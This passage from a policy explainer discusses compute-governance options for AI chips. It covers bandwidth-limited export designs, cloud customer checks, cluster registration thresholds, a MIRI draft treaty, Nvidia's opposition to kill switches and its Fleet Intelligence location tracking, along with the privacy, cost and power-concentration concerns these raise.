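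Other designs would limit what a chip can do. In 2023 the bureau asked for public comments on a product containing up to 256 AI chips that could communicate freely among themselves but could exchange data with the outside at only 1 GB per second in at least one direction. It suggested it might exempt such products from export controls. Moving 90 GB between two of them would take 90 seconds, compared with a tenth of a second over an H100's own links. That would make most large training runs impractical without affecting small ones or inference. Training methods that need less communication would make the limit less effective.

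Cloud companies could also check all their customers, wherever they are, as banks do. The November rule leads to such checks at foreign data centres, but only to find customers connected to restricted countries. A general rule would also cover an American start-up renting American chips. The checks could help prevent misuse if a company caught a customer using a false identity, but they would reveal little about a well-known developer whose models were unsafe.

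Governments can also require companies to register large computing clusters. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on numerical precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, published a much stricter draft treaty. It would require countries to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility and to ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per chip, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform that many operations, so a cluster at the limit would be of little use for breaking the ban.

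Of these measures, only such a treaty deals directly with loss of control, because it would restrict both American and Chinese developers. It would also affect far more people. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $400,000 at 2025 prices, an amount a university department might spend. If the limit included gaming cards, about 48 RTX 4090s would reach it, and a large internet café might own that many.

### Nvidia's objection and its change of position

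In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued against built-in controls on the grounds that any mechanism for disabling a GPU remotely would help hackers. It pointed out that its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It cited the Clipper Chip as a precedent. This 1993 encryption chip gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access destroyed users' trust.

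This is a good argument against a remote switch, since one stolen key could shut down thousands of machines at once. It is weaker against a location check, which reports where a chip is but cannot turn it off. Officials could also exempt scanners and cars by requiring controls only on data-centre chips.

Three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. It also signalled that it was open to limits on exports to American adversaries. An industry group that includes Nvidia had previously called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible, and Nvidia had earlier supported monitoring software that customers choose to use. Under the new requirement, a foreign cloud company that objects to Fleet Intelligence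 will have to do without Nvidia's chips. Owners can tamper with software more easily than with a check built into the chip.

Critics raise privacy concerns. Foreign companies may not want the US government to know where their machines are, and the Chinese government has already objected to tracking in Nvidia's hardware. Customer checks could expose more, because a record of who rents how much computing power can reveal a company's plans. The strength of this objection depends on the design, since a location check every few days would disclose much less than a log of each customer's work.

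Complying with the rules also costs money. One commenter on the 2022 rule told the bureau that many small and medium-sized businesses either wouldn't know whether they were following it or would restrict lawful sales out of caution. Google can hire lawyers to investigate who owns its customers, but a small data centre in Thailand may find it cheaper to turn some customers away.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warned in 2024 that badly designed controls could also concentrate power. If one government decides who may use large clusters, it can favour its allies or punish its critics, and companies that already have permission may lobby to keep newcomers out. A limit on the largest clusters would counter this by holding back the leading developers too. But if the government enforcing the limit exempted its own clusters, it would end up with more computing power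 than anyone it regulated.
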